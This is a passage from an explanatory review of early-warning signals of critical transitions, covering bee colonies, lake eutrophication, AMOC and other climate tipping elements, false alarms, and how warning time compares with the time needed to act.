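In the model, the queen lays up to L eggs a day, and fewer if the colony is small compared with w. Hive bees become foragers at a rate of up to α. This rate falls as the share of foragers rises, and σ sets how strongly it falls. Foragers die at rate m, the control parameter. With the study's parameter values, the colony reaches a transcritical bifurcation at m ≈ 0.355 per day. Two more detailed models, one with food stores and one with extra deaths among young bees, have the same kind of bifurcation, so critical slowing down should occur near it.

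Proverbio and colleagues simulated the simplest model at about ten death rates between 0.25 and 0.35 and tested whether they could detect a rising trend in variance and autocorrelation across these rates. With 365 days of data at each death rate, they found no lasting significant trend, whether they sampled every 0.1 days or far less often. When samples were less than 100 days apart, the trends became significant with about 1,600 days of data at each death rate. A single colony that passed through ten death rates would have to be observed for about 44 years to provide that much data.

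Frequent sampling helps so little because the model colony recovers slowly. The equations give a recovery rate k of about 0.013 per day at m = 0.25, so a disturbance takes some 75 days to shrink to about a third of its size. At m = 0.35 it takes more than three years. A year of data then covers only a fraction of one recovery, and measuring every few minutes adds almost no information about it. The paper reports that k falls only from 0.078 to 0.056, which is hard to reconcile with a bifurcation so close by. Meanwhile, the colony shrinks from about 7,400 bees to about 260, so a beekeeper could detect the decline simply by counting bees.

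But counting is slow and disturbs the colony, so the study measured hive temperature instead. Bees keep the hive near 35°C in summer, and a weak colony might do this less well. Sensors recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November 2018 in ten hives in northern Italy. All five hives treated against the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* survived, while four of the five left infested collapsed.

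Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, but they rose in healthy ones too. The table gives the AUC of each indicator's trend. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum | not tested | 0.48 |
| Slope of the power spectrum | not tested | 0.50 |

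With only ten hives, random guessing would often produce scores between 0.3 and 0.7, so none of these scores differs clearly from chance. Mean temperature did best, as expected before a transcritical bifurcation. But at the alarm threshold that worked best for the 20-minute data, it eventually triggered an alarm in all ten hives, with a median date of 20 September for infested hives and 23 September for healthy ones. With daily averages, it missed two infested hives and still triggered an alarm in all five healthy ones.

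Temperature was part of the problem because it did not always track the size of the colony. In several hives it stayed steady from August to October while the number of bees fell. The fluctuations were also red noise, which can imitate or hide slowing, and some sudden changes in the indicators coincided with people handling the sensors. The bee study is therefore strong evidence against using hive-temperature indicators to predict collapse, but only weak evidence against the theory of critical slowing down.

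### Why field results are so much weaker

O'Brien and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance of early-warning signals in lakes to the type of shift involved. If most abrupt changes in lakes are not critical transitions, there is no reason to expect recovery to slow before them. In support of this, only four of their 18 cases were critical transitions, and few of the freshwater papers that Capon et al. reviewed showed alternative stable states.

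This cannot be the whole explanation, because most of the indicators also failed to do well on the records that did approach a critical transition. The methods that combined several records in a rolling window detected on average only 53% of these transitions in monthly data. Either the lakes are misclassified in important cases, or the signals also fail before real critical transitions.

Short records are probably a large part of the reason. Dai and colleagues averaged over at least 46 yeast cultures in the same condition, but a lake manager has only one lake to measure. The records that O'Brien and colleagues used ended at the transition and had a median length of 17 years. Yearly data would give 17 points over that period, but a single window should hold at least 30 to 50. Monthly data provide more points but contain strong seasonal cycles, which analysts must remove without removing the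 signal.

The strength of a warning signal also depends on which variable is measured. O'Brien and colleagues treated each genus of plankton as a possible source of warning for the whole community, but some genera may show little slowing, like the adult prey and predators in the model of Boerlijst and colleagues. Links between places can weaken the signal further. In a doctoral thesis, Dai (2014) found that the indicators rose less in connected yeast populations than in isolated ones. Laboratory populations also lack a fluctuating environment and ties to many other species, as Kardar (2013) points out in a commentary on the original yeast study.

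Peter Lake had all these complications, and the signals still appeared there. Unlike at most monitored lakes, the researchers controlled the driver, knew which part of the food web it would destabilise, measured often and had a reference lake. This suggests that better monitoring could narrow the gap, at least where a critical transition is plausible, although few managers will ever have all four advantages.

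In many cases, direct signs of stress may give better warning. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, gradually poisoned populations of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, and tracked individuals automatically. The responses came in a predictable sequence that began with slower swimming. Watching for such changes requires knowing the species well, but it doesn't depend on the collapse involving a bifurcation.

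## Tests in the climate system

Climate researchers have no equivalent of Paul Lake, which Carpenter's team left undisturbed as a control. They can look for slowing recovery in records from before ancient climate shifts, in present-day measurements, or in simulations that they drive to collapse. The results so far have been hard to reconcile.

### Eight ancient shifts

In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008) examined eight abrupt changes, from the end of greenhouse Earth about 34 million years ago, when ice caps formed, to the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. They applied the usual sliding-window procedure to the data before each shift. Lag-1 autocorrelation rose in all eight cases, with Kendall's tau between 0.17 and 0.83.

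Comparison with randomised series weakened this result. Only three of the rises were very unlikely to be chance: those before the end of greenhouse Earth, the end of the last glaciation and the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold spell that interrupted the warming after the last ice age. These three came from the most detailed records, with more than 450 points each. About half of the eight rises could easily have arisen by chance, although the probability of all eight arising that way was 0.003. But Dakos and colleagues chose all eight records because they contain a shift, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

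The spacing of the data limits what such records can show. The North African record has only about 30 points before the shift, almost a century apart. In the core that Trauth and colleagues studied, short dry events began more than a thousand years before the transition. Samples almost a century apart would miss many of these events.

In the greenhouse record, the points are more than 10,000 years apart, yet their autocorrelation is between about 0.8 and 0.9. The process that slowed down took tens of thousands of years to recover from a disturbance, so it was neither weather nor vegetation. The sediment may also have contributed to the autocorrelation. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) note in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* that burrowing animals raise autocorrelation by mixing sediment layers, and that the amount of mixing can change with the climate.

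Dakos and colleagues also warned that ice caps and ocean heat content respond slowly compared with today's rise in carbon dioxide, so these parts of the climate may show no detectable slowing within a century.

### Slowing in the North Atlantic

Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004. It weakened by a few million cubic metres per second until 2012 and then strengthened. To get a longer record, researchers use fingerprints, which are temperatures or salinities that they expect to vary with the current. The most common fingerprint is the surface temperature of the subpolar gyre, a region south of Greenland that has cooled while most of the ocean has warmed. A weaker AMOC would bring less heat there.

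In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, Boers (2021) used four temperature indices starting in 1870 and four salinity indices starting in 1900. He calculated their variance and autocorrelation and, as Smith and colleagues later did, estimated the recovery rate k by regression, using a method that allows both the strength and the persistence of the disturbances to vary. Nearly all the indicators changed significantly in the direction theory predicts. Over about a century, k fell from around 1 to nearly 0. Boers concluded that the AMOC might have lost almost all its stability and might be close to a critical transition.

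Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated a date for the collapse. They took monthly temperatures in the subpolar gyre from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global average to remove global warming. They assumed that the AMOC is approaching a fold, that the driver was constant until some year and has since moved towards the threshold at a steady rate, and that the noise is white with constant strength.

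Under these assumptions, k can be calculated from the variance, and k² should fall linearly over time. In the best fit, k² starts to fall in 1924 and reaches zero in 2057. A second method, which fitted the whole model without sliding windows, gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109.

The data cover only a small part of the decline in k. The last 50-year window is centred on about 1995, when k on the published fitted line had fallen by only about a third since 1924. That corresponds to a rise in variance of just under 50%. The rest of the decline to zero is extrapolated. A straight line through the 1924 and 1995 values of k, rather than k², would reach zero around 2150.

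The choice between k and k² depends on the type of bifurcation. Lohmann (2026) points out in *Predicting tipping points* that in some simple AMOC models the strong circulation loses stability through a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, where k itself falls in proportion to the distance to the bifurcation. Boers's estimates of k fell almost in a straight line, but this is weak evidence against a fold because long windows blur the shape of the decline.

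The date is also sensitive to the correction for global warming. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen repeated the calculation with two other corrections:

| Global average subtracted | Estimated tipping year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Earlier researchers had subtracted the global average once. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen subtracted it twice because this best matched another estimate of the AMOC, which showed a drop of 3 million cubic metres per second between 1957 and 2004. Their mid-century date therefore depends partly on a past weakening that oceanographers still dispute. The confidence intervals account for random error if the model is right, but not for the possibility that the model or the fingerprint is wrong.

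### Old thermometers and a hidden current

In 1900, sailors sampled the North Atlantic with buckets. Automatic buoys now take more accurate readings, and there are far more measurements. Ben-Yami, Skiba and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in critical slowing down indicators of observation-based fingerprints*, showed that missing data, instrument biases and the processing meant to correct them can all distort indicators of critical slowing down.

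Rietkerk and colleagues give the example of EN4.2.1, a salinity data set in which missing measurements are replaced with the average for 1971 to 2000. Early decades have the most gaps, so the early record shows artificially little variation, and both variance and autocorrelation can rise as real measurements replace the average. Boers's correction for changing noise does not solve this, because the change is in the data rather than in the disturbances.

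The signal may remain despite these problems. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds significant slowing in several temperature and salinity fingerprints, even after carrying measurement uncertainties through the whole calculation. It advises against using such indicators to calculate a tipping date.

A second objection is that the fingerprints may not track the AMOC. The physicist Tim Palmer, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at early-warning signals for a collapse*, pointed out that the AMOC is a three-dimensional circulation that extends into the deep ocean. Winds, clouds and pollution particles also affect surface temperature south of Greenland. The subpolar gyre is itself a candidate for tipping, so its temperature could show critical slowing down independently of the AMOC. *Recent and early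 20th century destabilization of the subpolar North Atlantic* reports signs in shell records that the region lost stability during two periods, and no AMOC collapse followed the earlier one.

Lohmann adds that even a perfect record of the AMOC's strength might not help. In several models, the strength shows no warning before a collapse because critical slowing down barely affects it, as with the predators in the model of Boerlijst and colleagues. In observations of temperature and salinity, neighbouring regions show opposite trends in variability, so an analyst who tries enough regions will find some where variability is rising.

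Changing noise remains a problem. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assume that the noise amplitude σ is constant, but warming also changes the weather that disturbs the ocean. Boers allows the noise to change, but his method must still distinguish persistent disturbances from slow recovery.

Both analyses also assume that the AMOC stays close to its stable state as conditions change. Lohmann simulated a fold with a fast-moving driver 10,000 times. Variance and autocorrelation rose sharply only long after the driver had passed the threshold. Using sliding windows and removing trends weakened the signal further.

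### A signal from the salt budget

A quantity with a direct role in the collapse might work better than statistics from an uncertain fingerprint, which can be hard to interpret. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, looked for such a quantity by simulating an AMOC collapse in the Community Earth System Model. They kept greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels and slowly increased the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic, reaching 0.66 million cubic metres per second after 2,200 years.

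The circulation weakened gradually for many centuries. Then, from about year 1758, it collapsed from 10 million to 2 million cubic metres per second within a century. The inflow of fresh water rose by only 0.03 million cubic metres per second in that time, so feedbacks inside the ocean caused most of the collapse.

The proposed indicator is the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across latitude 34°S, the southern edge of the Atlantic. When the indicator is negative, the AMOC brings salt into the Atlantic on balance. A weaker AMOC then brings less salt, which weakens it further. In the simulation, the indicator fell for centuries, then began to rise about 25 years before the collapse (range 9 to 41 years). Its variance also rose before the collapse.

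In reconstructions that combine ocean measurements with models, the real value is below zero and has fallen over the past 40 years. Van Westen and colleagues conclude that the AMOC is on course to tip, but say the records are too short to show how far away the minimum is. An attempt to predict the minimum from 100 years of data in the simulation also failed.

A falling value is weaker evidence than a minimum because the decline alone cannot show whether the AMOC will tip. Under high emissions, current climate models project a decline of about 1,060 cubic metres per second each year over this century, similar to the 1,200 in the reconstructions, yet this feedback does not tip their AMOC before 2100. The models may be further from the threshold, since they start from positive values, which observations contradict.

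The simulation also let van Westen and colleagues test the older methods on a collapse whose date they knew. They applied Boers's procedure to gyre temperatures and found no consistent rise in variance and autocorrelation over various 300-year periods before the collapse. The method of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave a good date when both indicators rose in the chosen stretch of data, but failed on most 150-year stretches. Both indicators do rise in the observed record, which is about 150 years long, so the published date could be right, but the simulation gives little reason to trust it.

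Other simulated collapses show that detecting a warning depends on where and for how long the ocean is measured. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in another climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring, and the strength of the signal varied with latitude. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) reports that a different analysis of the same model found no rise in variance or autocorrelation. It finds that the best signals in the Community Earth System Model come from temperature and salinity at 34°S, and that there are no effective signals along the monitored lines at 26°N and 60°N. Instruments have also measured the Atlantic at 34°S, but only since 2009.

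The path of the Gulf Stream could provide another physical signal. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) used an ocean model with much finer detail and found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward trend near Cape Hatteras since 1993. Van Westen and Dijkstra take this as indirect evidence that the AMOC is already weakening, but the precursor in their simulation was an abrupt jump.

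Added fresh water caused all these collapses. In the later simulations where the AMOC's collapse depended on the rate of warming, surface heating caused much of the weakening, so an early-warning signal that works for collapses caused by fresh water may not work there.

### Twenty-seven models without the signal

Climate models can provide many versions of the same century, which observations of the Atlantic cannot. *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation in historical CMIP6 simulations* (Boers et al., October 2026) looked for critical slowing down in simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 climate models. It applied three indicators to AMOC strength at two latitudes and to the temperature of the subpolar gyre.

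No model showed critical slowing down in the temperature index, unlike the observations. Most models also showed none in the strength of the current, though individual runs of some did, even under a strict test. The study concludes that the AMOC in these models is not losing stability. It also argues that the observed slowing down in North Atlantic temperatures probably comes from a change in the AMOC, because nothing else in the models produces it, and that it could indicate a real loss of stability.

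The argument has some force because natural variability did not trigger a false alarm in the temperature index of any of the 27 models, which are the closest thing to a set of reference lakes for the AMOC. But the models' temperatures lack the gaps and bucket measurements of the observed record, so the comparison cannot rule out a measurement artefact. The argument also assumes that the models represent every other influence on the gyre correctly but get the AMOC's stability wrong. That is possible, since models of this kind probably do make the AMOC too stable, but it is a strong assumption.

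Results from older models were less clear-cut. In 2021, Boers found that k fell significantly for the AMOC's strength in six of 15 models and for the temperature index in three others. Because k did not also fall significantly for the AMOC's strength in those three, the index is a doubtful guide to the AMOC's stability in those models.

### Agreement and dispute among 61 experts

In June 2026, 61 specialists in oceans, climate, past climates and dynamical systems met to discuss whether the AMOC could collapse. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes the workshop. Participants broadly agreed that statistical early-warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. They were concerned about false alarms and thought the signals were not informative enough without a deeper physical understanding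 of the system.

They also agreed that human-caused warming will weaken the AMOC, and that 20 years of direct measurements are not yet enough to distinguish this weakening from natural variation. They further agreed that the evidence for a complete collapse during cold periods such as the Younger Dryas is less robust than researchers once thought, although the AMOC's strength and structure almost certainly changed. The slowing that Dakos and colleagues found before the end of the Younger Dryas is therefore poor evidence of any warning signs that would precede a total collapse or a recovery from one.

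The experts disagreed most about whether the AMOC has weakened since about 1850. They also disagreed about whether the cool patch south of Greenland reliably indicates the AMOC's strength, and whether realistic warming could tip the circulation into a self-reinforcing decline. Most found it plausible that the AMOC has more than one stable state, but the chance of it moving between them remains contested. These disputes matter for the studies by Boers and by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, because a temperature index from the cool patch can give warning of an AMOC collapse only if the patch's temperature follows the AMOC's strength and the AMOC can tip.

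The argument over past weakening has continued. Rahmstorf, Caesar and colleagues concluded in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (November 2026) that several lines of evidence together strongly support a past and continuing slowdown of uncertain size and timing. If they are right, the fingerprints are more credible measures of the AMOC's strength. But a current can weaken steadily without approaching a fold, just as the pasture with a capacity of 5 thins out without collapsing.

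If the AMOC tips, it might not shut down completely, because sinking could stop in one region and continue in another. In the model in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025), two such regions tip one after the other. Different measured quantities then show different trends, which makes it hard to tell whether a partial or full collapse is coming, or when.

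### Greenland and the Amazon

Researchers have also reported signs of slowing in parts of the climate other than the AMOC. *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements* (Planetary Security Initiative, 2025) summarises a review by Boers and colleagues, which concludes that the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the South American monsoon have lost stability in recent decades. The review warns that connections between these systems can make the signals harder to interpret, because slowing in one system can spread to another that is not close to a threshold, and a sudden shift in one can tip another with little warning.

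Boers and Rypdal reported in 2021 that the western part of the Greenland ice sheet appeared close to a tipping point. Rietkerk and colleagues raise a problem with the ice-core melt records on which such work relies. A melt layer forms only when the surface gets warm enough, so a core from a cold period records hardly any of the fluctuations in temperature. As the climate warms, the same fluctuations begin to appear in the record.

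A test with artificial data showed that a warming trend and an instrument with a threshold can together produce false signs of a loss of stability. The average of a noisy series stayed at −1 for the first half and then rose steadily to 4, and only values above 0 were recorded. Variance and autocorrelation both rose significantly, and Boers's corrected recovery rate indicated a loss of stability, although there was none in the data.

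Even a real slowing would also not show which state Greenland was heading for. Lohmann describes ice-sheet simulations with several stable states besides the present one, including some in which only the northern or only the southern ice survives. The south is closer to melting but gets far more snow, so the two parts need not collapse together.

A 2022 study by Boulton, Lenton and Boers reported a pronounced loss of resilience in the Amazon since the early 2000s. But long satellite records of vegetation combine several instruments, which have generally become more numerous and more accurate. Averaging over more instruments removes more measurement noise, which raises autocorrelation and makes the forest seem to recover more slowly.

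Rietkerk and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which nothing lost stability. Autocorrelation and the corrected recovery rate both gave a false warning, while variance fell. Such opposite trends are again a reason to doubt the warning, though the falling measurement noise might mask a real increase in the forest's fluctuations.

The Amazon's loss of resilience may nevertheless be real. Rietkerk and colleagues note that it seems to be associated with drought and human disturbance, which makes biological sense. If the loss is real, the forest recovers more slowly from dry years, which matters whether or not it has a tipping point. Lohmann adds that a drying forest might thin out in patches or survive in some regions instead of collapsing everywhere at once.

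### Sea ice and other false alarms

Arctic sea ice can show slowing with no threshold ahead. In complex climate models, as Rietkerk and colleagues note, summer ice shrinks roughly in proportion to global warming, and the loss is reversible. Some researchers once expected the summer ice to vanish abruptly because melting reinforces itself, as dark water absorbs more sunlight than the bright ice it replaces.

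In *False alarms*, Wagner and Eisenman (2015) used an idealised climate model in which the ice disappears without a bifurcation. As the climate warmed, the autocorrelation of the summer ice area still rose, while its variance fell.

A change in how much heat the surface can store is enough to produce that pattern. Suppose a surface has heat capacity C, loses extra heat at a rate B for each degree of warming, and receives random heating of strength s. Its recovery rate is B/C, and the variance of its temperature is s²/(2BC). If open water replaces ice and C doubles while the stabilizing feedback B stays the same, the recovery rate falls by half, as it might on the way to a tipping point. But the variance also falls by half, because the same random heating now changes the temperature less.

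Volcanic eruptions can cause false alarms in both indicators at once. Rietkerk and colleagues examined a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include the huge 1257 eruption of Samalas in Indonesia. By the usual test, autocorrelation rose significantly across 20% of the Earth's surface and variance across 24%. Chance alone should produce about 5% on average, but neighbouring places warm and cool together, so the same false alarm can appear across a large area. After allowing for this, neither result was significant.

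One proposal is to replace the usual significance test with a comparison of explanations, illustrated with a simple AMOC model. In this model, the AMOC has a tipping point if the salt feedback is strong and declines smoothly if it is weak, but all three indicators rise in both cases. If an analyst measured a Kendall's tau of 0.3, the result would be significant compared with random noise, and a careless reader might conclude that tipping is more than 95% likely.

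But in this example, the smooth version produces a tau of about 0.3 roughly five times as often as the tipping version. If experts beforehand considered a smooth decline twice as likely as tipping, the supposed warning lowers the probability of tipping from 33% to 9% (odds of 0.5 × 0.191, or about 0.096). If they considered the two equally likely, it lowers the probability from 50% to 16%.

Rietkerk and colleagues chose these numbers only as an illustration. Estimating the real ratio for the AMOC would require realistic simulations both with and without a collapse, and confidence that the Atlantic behaves like one of them. Researchers also cannot check the method against earlier cases, as earthquake forecasters can, because no one has yet observed a large human-caused tipping event in any part of the climate.

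## Warning time and the time needed to act

A correct warning prevents a collapse only if it leaves enough time to respond. People first have to collect enough data to detect a trend, then decide on a response and carry it out. The response then has to change the driver, and the system has to react to that change. A warning helps if these steps together take less time than remains before the tipping point, or slightly more where a temporary overshoot is safe.

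### A worked example in years

Suppose the nutrient inflow to a lake is rising steadily and will reach a fold in 40 years. At the start, the lake's recovery time, 1/k, is three months. The manager estimates the variance from the past ten years of data. Ten years is 40 recovery times, so the data contain about as much information as 40 independent measurements, and the estimate has a standard error of 22% even if the lake never changes.

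Before a fold, the variance doubles only when the distance to the threshold has shrunk to a quarter of its initial value, which here takes 30 years. The ten-year window adds to the delay because it averages over past data. Acting on a smaller rise gives more time, but small rises occur by chance more often than large ones.

| Rise in variance that triggers the alarm | Typical year of the alarm | Years left | Chance of the same rise in one window if the lake is not changing |
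|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19 | 21 | 13% |
| 50% | 27 | 13 | 2% |
| 100% | 34 | 6 | 0.02% |

If most of the nutrients come from a sewage pipe, the town might need two years to decide, two to divert the pipe and one for the lake to respond. Even the latest alarm comes early enough for this five-year process. If the nutrients come from farm soil, it might take two years to decide, three to change how farmers use fertiliser, twelve until the phosphorus stored in the soil has drained enough for the inflow to stop rising, and one for the lake to respond. Only the 25% alarm comes early enough for this 18-year process. But with that setting, the manager of an unchanging lake would have a more than 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 40 years, because that period contains four separate windows.

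Detecting an approaching transition can take all the time available to act. A system that recovers in a day needs 40 days of data, and one that recovers in a year needs 40 years for the same precision. In Proverbio and colleagues' simulations of bee colonies, detection needed about 1,600 days of data at each death rate, but mites and the virus associated with them can destroy a real colony within one or two years.

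The deadline also depends on the purpose of the action. Du Plessis and colleagues distinguish mitigation, which tries to prevent the shift, from adaptation, which prepares for it. A water company that arranges a second supply doesn't have to change the lake, so it needs only enough time to decide and build.

### Fishing limits and fallen trees

In 2009, Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock used a model of a lake fishery to ask whether warnings could come early enough to prevent a collapse. In the model, a large predatory fish eats a smaller fish, which in turn eats the predator's young. Each species can keep the other's numbers down, so the lake can stay in either of two regimes. Catching too many predators can tip the lake into the regime dominated by the smaller fish. Building houses along the shore can do the same, because it removes trees that would otherwise fall into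 the water and shelter young fish.

The time available to prevent a permanent change depended on its cause. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), cutting the catch could still prevent one ten years into the shift, while habitat restoration had to start at least 45 years before it. Carpenter explained in Environmental Protection's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009) that the difference arises because trees take too long to grow.

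The indicators rose strongly only once the shift had begun. A fishing ban could still avert the shift at that point, but restoring the trees would have had to start decades earlier. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) therefore limits the indicators' use to cases where managers can change the driver quickly and act as soon as the indicators rise. Biggs and her co-authors suggested that researchers look for critical levels of an indicator instead of changes in it. A manager would then know to act when the indicator reached that level, whereas a rising trend can go on for decades.

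### Phosphorus from pipes and from soil

Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, varied the speed of the response as well as the driver. They used a model of phosphorus in the soil, water and sediment of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, and added a factory pipe that discharges straight into the water. Phosphorus inputs rose for 300 years, and the lake became rich in algae somewhere between years 225 and 275. They then reran the simulations with a manager who intervened a given number of years before the shift, in one of three ways:

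- a slow response, which starts after ten years and takes another 50 to halve the inputs;
- an intermediate response, which starts after five years and takes ten to cut them by 90%;
- a fast response, which starts at once and ends all inputs within two years.

For the pipe, even the slow response prevented the shift if the manager had 30 years' notice. For farm runoff, the fast response needed at least 35 years' notice and the slow one at least 70, because the soil keeps releasing phosphorus long after farmers stop adding it.

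Contamin and Ellison also tested how much notice six indicators could give. The best two gave up to 40 years' notice when the pipe was the cause, but only about five years when it was farm runoff. The warning for the pipe was early enough even for a slow manager. Managers needed more notice for runoff, and the warning came some 30 years too late for even the fastest one. Runoff is harder to detect because it varies with the weather, and this variation grows as the runoff increases.

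These figures are probably optimistic, since Contamin and Ellison tuned each indicator's sensitivity to give the fewest errors. Their best indicator also relied on knowledge of the lake. It was based on sharp spikes of phosphorus within each summer, which appear when the sediment starts to release its store, so it detected that process rather than a general slowing of recovery. In the model, acting late still helped the lake recover sooner.

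### Stopping a bloom in a real lake

Michael Pace and colleagues tested the whole sequence from warning to action to recovery in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017). Cyanobacteria are microbes that form toxic green scums on nutrient-rich lakes. The researchers gradually added nutrients to a small lake in Michigan, monitored indicators such as variance and autocorrelation, and stopped adding nutrients once the indicators exceeded limits they had set beforehand. For comparison, they kept adding nutrients to a second lake and added none to a third.

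After the nutrient additions stopped, algal pigments, oxygen saturation and pH fell quickly to levels similar to those in the lake without added nutrients. A large bloom developed in the lake that continued to receive nutrients. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom, as Pace says in Samarrai (2017), *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*. In PBS Wisconsin's *Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms*, Carpenter, a co-author, puts the warning time at two to about six weeks, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts.

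Two weeks' warning was enough because almost every step of the response was quick. In related experiments, the team took readings every five minutes and computed the indicators over 28 days, so detection took weeks instead of years. Because the limits were set in advance, the team had no decision left to make. The researchers were also adding all the extra nutrients themselves, so they could stop at once, with no farmers to persuade and no phosphorus-laden fields upstream. A manager whose lake lies below farmland could have done little with the same warning, except perhaps treat the algae directly. Engineers who train AI models have similar control over many of their settings, so a short warning may be useful to them too.

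The experiment had only one lake of each kind, and lakes differ in how readily they bloom. It also doesn't show how much the early timing mattered, because the researchers didn't test stopping the nutrients later, when the bloom was in full growth. But it shows that people can act on these indicators in a real lake and get the result they want.

Pace and colleagues themselves regard early warnings as second best. They consider it safer to keep nutrients low from the start.

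### The price of a false alarm

The cost of acting determines whether an early, unreliable alarm is better than a late, reliable one. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 lakes will collapse, and that each collapse costs €10 million. A sensitive alarm catches 18 of the 20 but also goes off at 294 of the other 980 lakes. It comes early, so the action works in 80% of the lakes that need it. A strict alarm catches 12 and goes off at 49 of the others, but it comes so late that the action works in 40%. Acting immediately at every lake prevents every collapse. The table gives the total cost of collapses and actions in millions of euros.

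| Policy | Action costs €50,000 per lake | €200,000 | €500,000 | €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at every lake | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Act on the sensitive alarm | 72 | 118 | 212 | 368 |
| Act on the strict alarm | 155 | 164 | 183 | 213 |
| Never act | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Each policy is the cheapest at one of these prices. If the action costs very little, no one needs a warning, as Du Plessis and colleagues point out. If it costs a great deal, even the better-targeted alarm isn't worth following. In general, responding to an alarm is cheaper than ignoring it if

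probability of collapse after the alarm × chance that the action works × cost of a collapse > cost of the action

For the strict alarm, the left side is 12/61 × 0.4 × €10 million, or about €790,000. Waiting for more data usually raises the first factor and lowers the second, so it can be best to act well before anyone is sure.

Contamin and Ellison used a rough version of this calculation. Their error score weights a warning that comes too late to prevent the shift five times as heavily as one that comes before there is anything to detect. A score of 30 could mean that 30% of the warnings came too early or that 6% came too late. They chose the factor of five arbitrarily and report that other weights would not change the broad results.

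The same reasoning explains why Proverbio and colleagues, despite their poor results, think an imperfect alert a month ahead could be worthwhile in beekeeping if it leads to preventive action. But with the 20-minute data, their mean-temperature alarm went off in all ten hives, so a beekeeper who acted on it would have treated every hive, which can be done without sensors.

The calculation is harder when one group bears the burden of acting and another would suffer from the collapse. A farmer who has to give up fertiliser and a hotel owner on the shore would choose different alarm levels for the same lake. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest giving such groups a "dashboard" of warnings, each tuned to a different deadline and set of losses.

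### Forecasts with a deadline

The 2024 review by Dakos and colleagues found that early warnings performed well in most published case studies. However, detecting a signal before a past shift does not establish that anyone could have responded in time. A prediction that a lake will tip at some unspecified date is also impossible to refute. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore argue in their October 2026 paper that a forecast needs a fixed horizon, such as the next ten years. Near a fold, one can produce and score such forecasts as follows:

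1. Estimate k² from the record up to today.
2. Extend its trend in a straight line to the end of the horizon.
3. Forecast tipping if the extended value falls below a chosen limit.
4. Do this for many systems, including some that do not tip within the horizon, and count the hits and false alarms.
5. Repeat with other limits and choose the best one.

In the pasture with a capacity of 10, if grazing pressure c rises by 0.02 a year and k is measured per year, k² falls from 0.221 to 0.036 over the 25 years between c = 2 and c = 2.5. The extended line reaches zero 4.9 years later, close to the 5.2 years that grazing takes to reach the fold. With a limit of zero, the method correctly forecasts no tipping within three years and tipping within ten. With a limit of 0.02, it would raise a false alarm for the three-year horizon, since the extended value is then 0.014. A cautious farmer might accept that.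 The response time should determine the horizon, because a farmer who needs six years to reduce the herd gains nothing from a three-year forecast, however accurate.

One way to combine misses and false alarms is a score called informedness:

informedness = share of tipping systems caught + share of other systems correctly left alone − 1

Informedness is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for guessing, and it does not depend on how rare tipping is. In the example of the 1,000 lakes, the sensitive alarm scores 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60 and the strict one 0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55. The scores are close, but using the sensitive alarm instead of the strict one saves €46 million when the action costs €200,000 per lake and loses €29 million when it costs €500,000. Informedness treats a miss and a false alarm as equally serious. Du Plessis and colleagues note that one can weight the errors by their costs instead.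 They also recommend scoring forecasts that give a probability, which the cost rule above requires.

A trend in k provides much less than this. Extending it assumes that the driver keeps changing as before, that the same part of the system remains the slowest to recover, and that the system is close enough to the bifurcation for the straight line to hold. A smaller shift may also come first. Even if the trend correctly points to a fold, the water company cannot use it to predict whether the lake will turn turbid within a month or over a decade, or how bad the water will then be. Predicting either requires a model of the whole landscape, including the valley on the other side of the hill.

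A forecast can also cause losses long before the predicted shift happens, as Du Plessis and colleagues note of financial markets. They also cite evidence that people cooperate less to avoid crossing a threshold when they are unsure where it lies. A vague warning may therefore lengthen the time needed to decide, leaving less of the lead time to act.

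## Whether AI training and scaling meet the theory's assumptions

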